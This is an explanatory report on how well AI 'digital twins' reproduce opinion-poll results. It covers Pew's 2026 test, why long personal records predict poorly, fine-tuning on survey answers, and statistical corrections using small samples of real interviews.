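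In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of whether digital twins could reproduce the results of its opinion polls. Smith reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, even when given people's earlier survey answers. Smith found large errors for Republicans and Black adults, exaggerated differences between groups, and almost unanimous answers.

These faults would badly distort the start of a simulated debate. If nearly all the agents start with the same opinion, they have little to argue about, and a researcher may mistake the initial agreement for a result of the discussion.

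The Pew Research Center has a stake in this question, since its work depends on interviewing people and it considers interviews essential to measuring opinion. But its results agree with earlier studies, which it had previously summarised as finding that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

The result for Republicans seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' 2026 version, in which the twins leaned conservative by an average of only 0.01 of a standard deviation on 92 questions related to ideology. However, the average lean can be small even when errors for one party are large, if those errors cancel out across questions or between parties.

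Questions about recent events are also difficult, because the events may be missing from both the person's record and the model's training data. Morris and colleagues' simulated voters did worst when asked how much they had heard about the strike on Venezuela. The researchers gave the model live news, but this did not help. News reports can describe an event without revealing how many people have been following it.

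### Why a long record can fail

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) observes that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every twin loses some information. How well a twin predicts a particular opinion depends on whether the record contains something related to it. For example, Park and colleagues note that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting someone's views on exercise.

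Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose that each question on a personality test has a correlation of r with support for a basic income, and that the test questions have a correlation of c with one another. The share of variance in support that k such questions can explain together is:

R² = k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

If each question has a correlation of r = 0.1 with the target answer and c = 0.3 with every other question, one question explains 1% of the variance in the target answer, ten explain 2.7% and 279 explain 3.3%. More questions could not raise this above r² / c, which also rounds to 3.3%. A single related question whose correlation with the target answer is 0.56 explains 31%.

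The example uses 279 questions because 279 of the 500 in Twin-2K-500 came from personality tests. They cover 26 characteristics, so together they would predict more than the formula suggests. Another 85 questions measure cognitive abilities. Very few of the 500 ask about policies, so the record is a poor source for political opinions despite its length.

Even when the record contains something relevant, the model may not use it. In Wang, Shan and Ku's study, for example, a stated income influenced the models more than eight of the person's own answers did. When Peng and colleagues replaced the full record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, the twins did about equally well. Either the summary kept nearly everything useful or the model had not been using most of the details.

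The model's existing knowledge can also override the record. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. The record included tests that showed the limits of people's numeracy and reasoning, but the twins' answers were still not similar enough to people's.

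### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model how people with certain records answer, which it might otherwise guess wrongly. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a downloadable model, on their participants' answers. Given interviews and survey answers, it scored 75.2% on the General Social Survey, compared with 72.8% for Opus 5.5 without such training. Its answers were also less distorted. Across the eight distortions they measured, it typically closed 69% of the gap between demographic personas and people, compared with about 54% for Opus 5.5.

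When the researchers fine-tuned the same model using demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, less than two points better than the demographic prompt. This is some of the clearest evidence that the main problem with demographic personas is missing information. Training a model on people's answers hardly helps if the persona doesn't distinguish between people who answer differently.

Fine-tuning has been less successful elsewhere. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 500 examples, and its accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 71.7% it reached with an ordinary prompt. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 did not beat the best version without fine-tuning either. They also tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on about ten million choices from psychology experiments, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest this may be because Centaur's base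 model is older or because their questions were too different from its training data.

The similarity of the questions also mattered in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which trained a model on European surveys, without interviews or individual people's records, to estimate how groups would answer. The researchers first tested it on unseen questions from the same families of surveys as its training data. On average, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for giving every group the national result.

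The trained model beat two baselines that many prompted models have failed to beat. On questions from outside those surveys, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with only a few examples in the prompt. A researcher who wants opinions on a new subject may therefore get better predictions from a stronger general model than from a smaller one trained on old surveys. These results are all for groups, so they don't show which method would better predict an individual's opinion.

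### Correcting the average with real interviews

A researcher can also ask a small number of real people the new question and use their answers to correct the simulation. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* examined corrections of this kind. In a common version, the researcher starts from the real answers and makes an adjustment based on the twins:

corrected average = average of real people interviewed + w × (average of all twins − average of those people's twins)

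Suppose 200 people rate a basic income at 0.3 on average, on the scale from −2 to 2. Their twins average 0.5, and a full set of 10,000 twins averages 0.6. This gap of 0.1 suggests that the 200 people are slightly less favourable than the population, so with w = 1 the corrected average is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If all the twins are too favourable by the same amount, subtracting one twin average from the other removes the error.

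How much this improves the estimate depends on the correlation r between twins and people on that question. With many more twins than interviews and the best choice of w, the corrected estimate is as precise as a larger survey of real people:

equivalent number of interviews = actual interviews / (1 − r²)

At the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, 200 interviews combined with twins would give an estimate as precise as about 208 interviews alone. A correlation of 0.5 would raise that to 267. The weight w also has to suit the quality of the twins. If r is 0.20 and the twins' answers vary 70% as much as people's, setting w to 1 makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the twins, equivalent to about 165 interviews alone.

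The correction also fixes only the average. In the example, the researcher would learn that the 10,000 twins' answers are too favourable by about 0.2 of a point and could lower each answer by that amount. The twins' average support for a basic income would then be right, but their order from least to most favourable would not change, and many twins would still support it when the people they represent do not.
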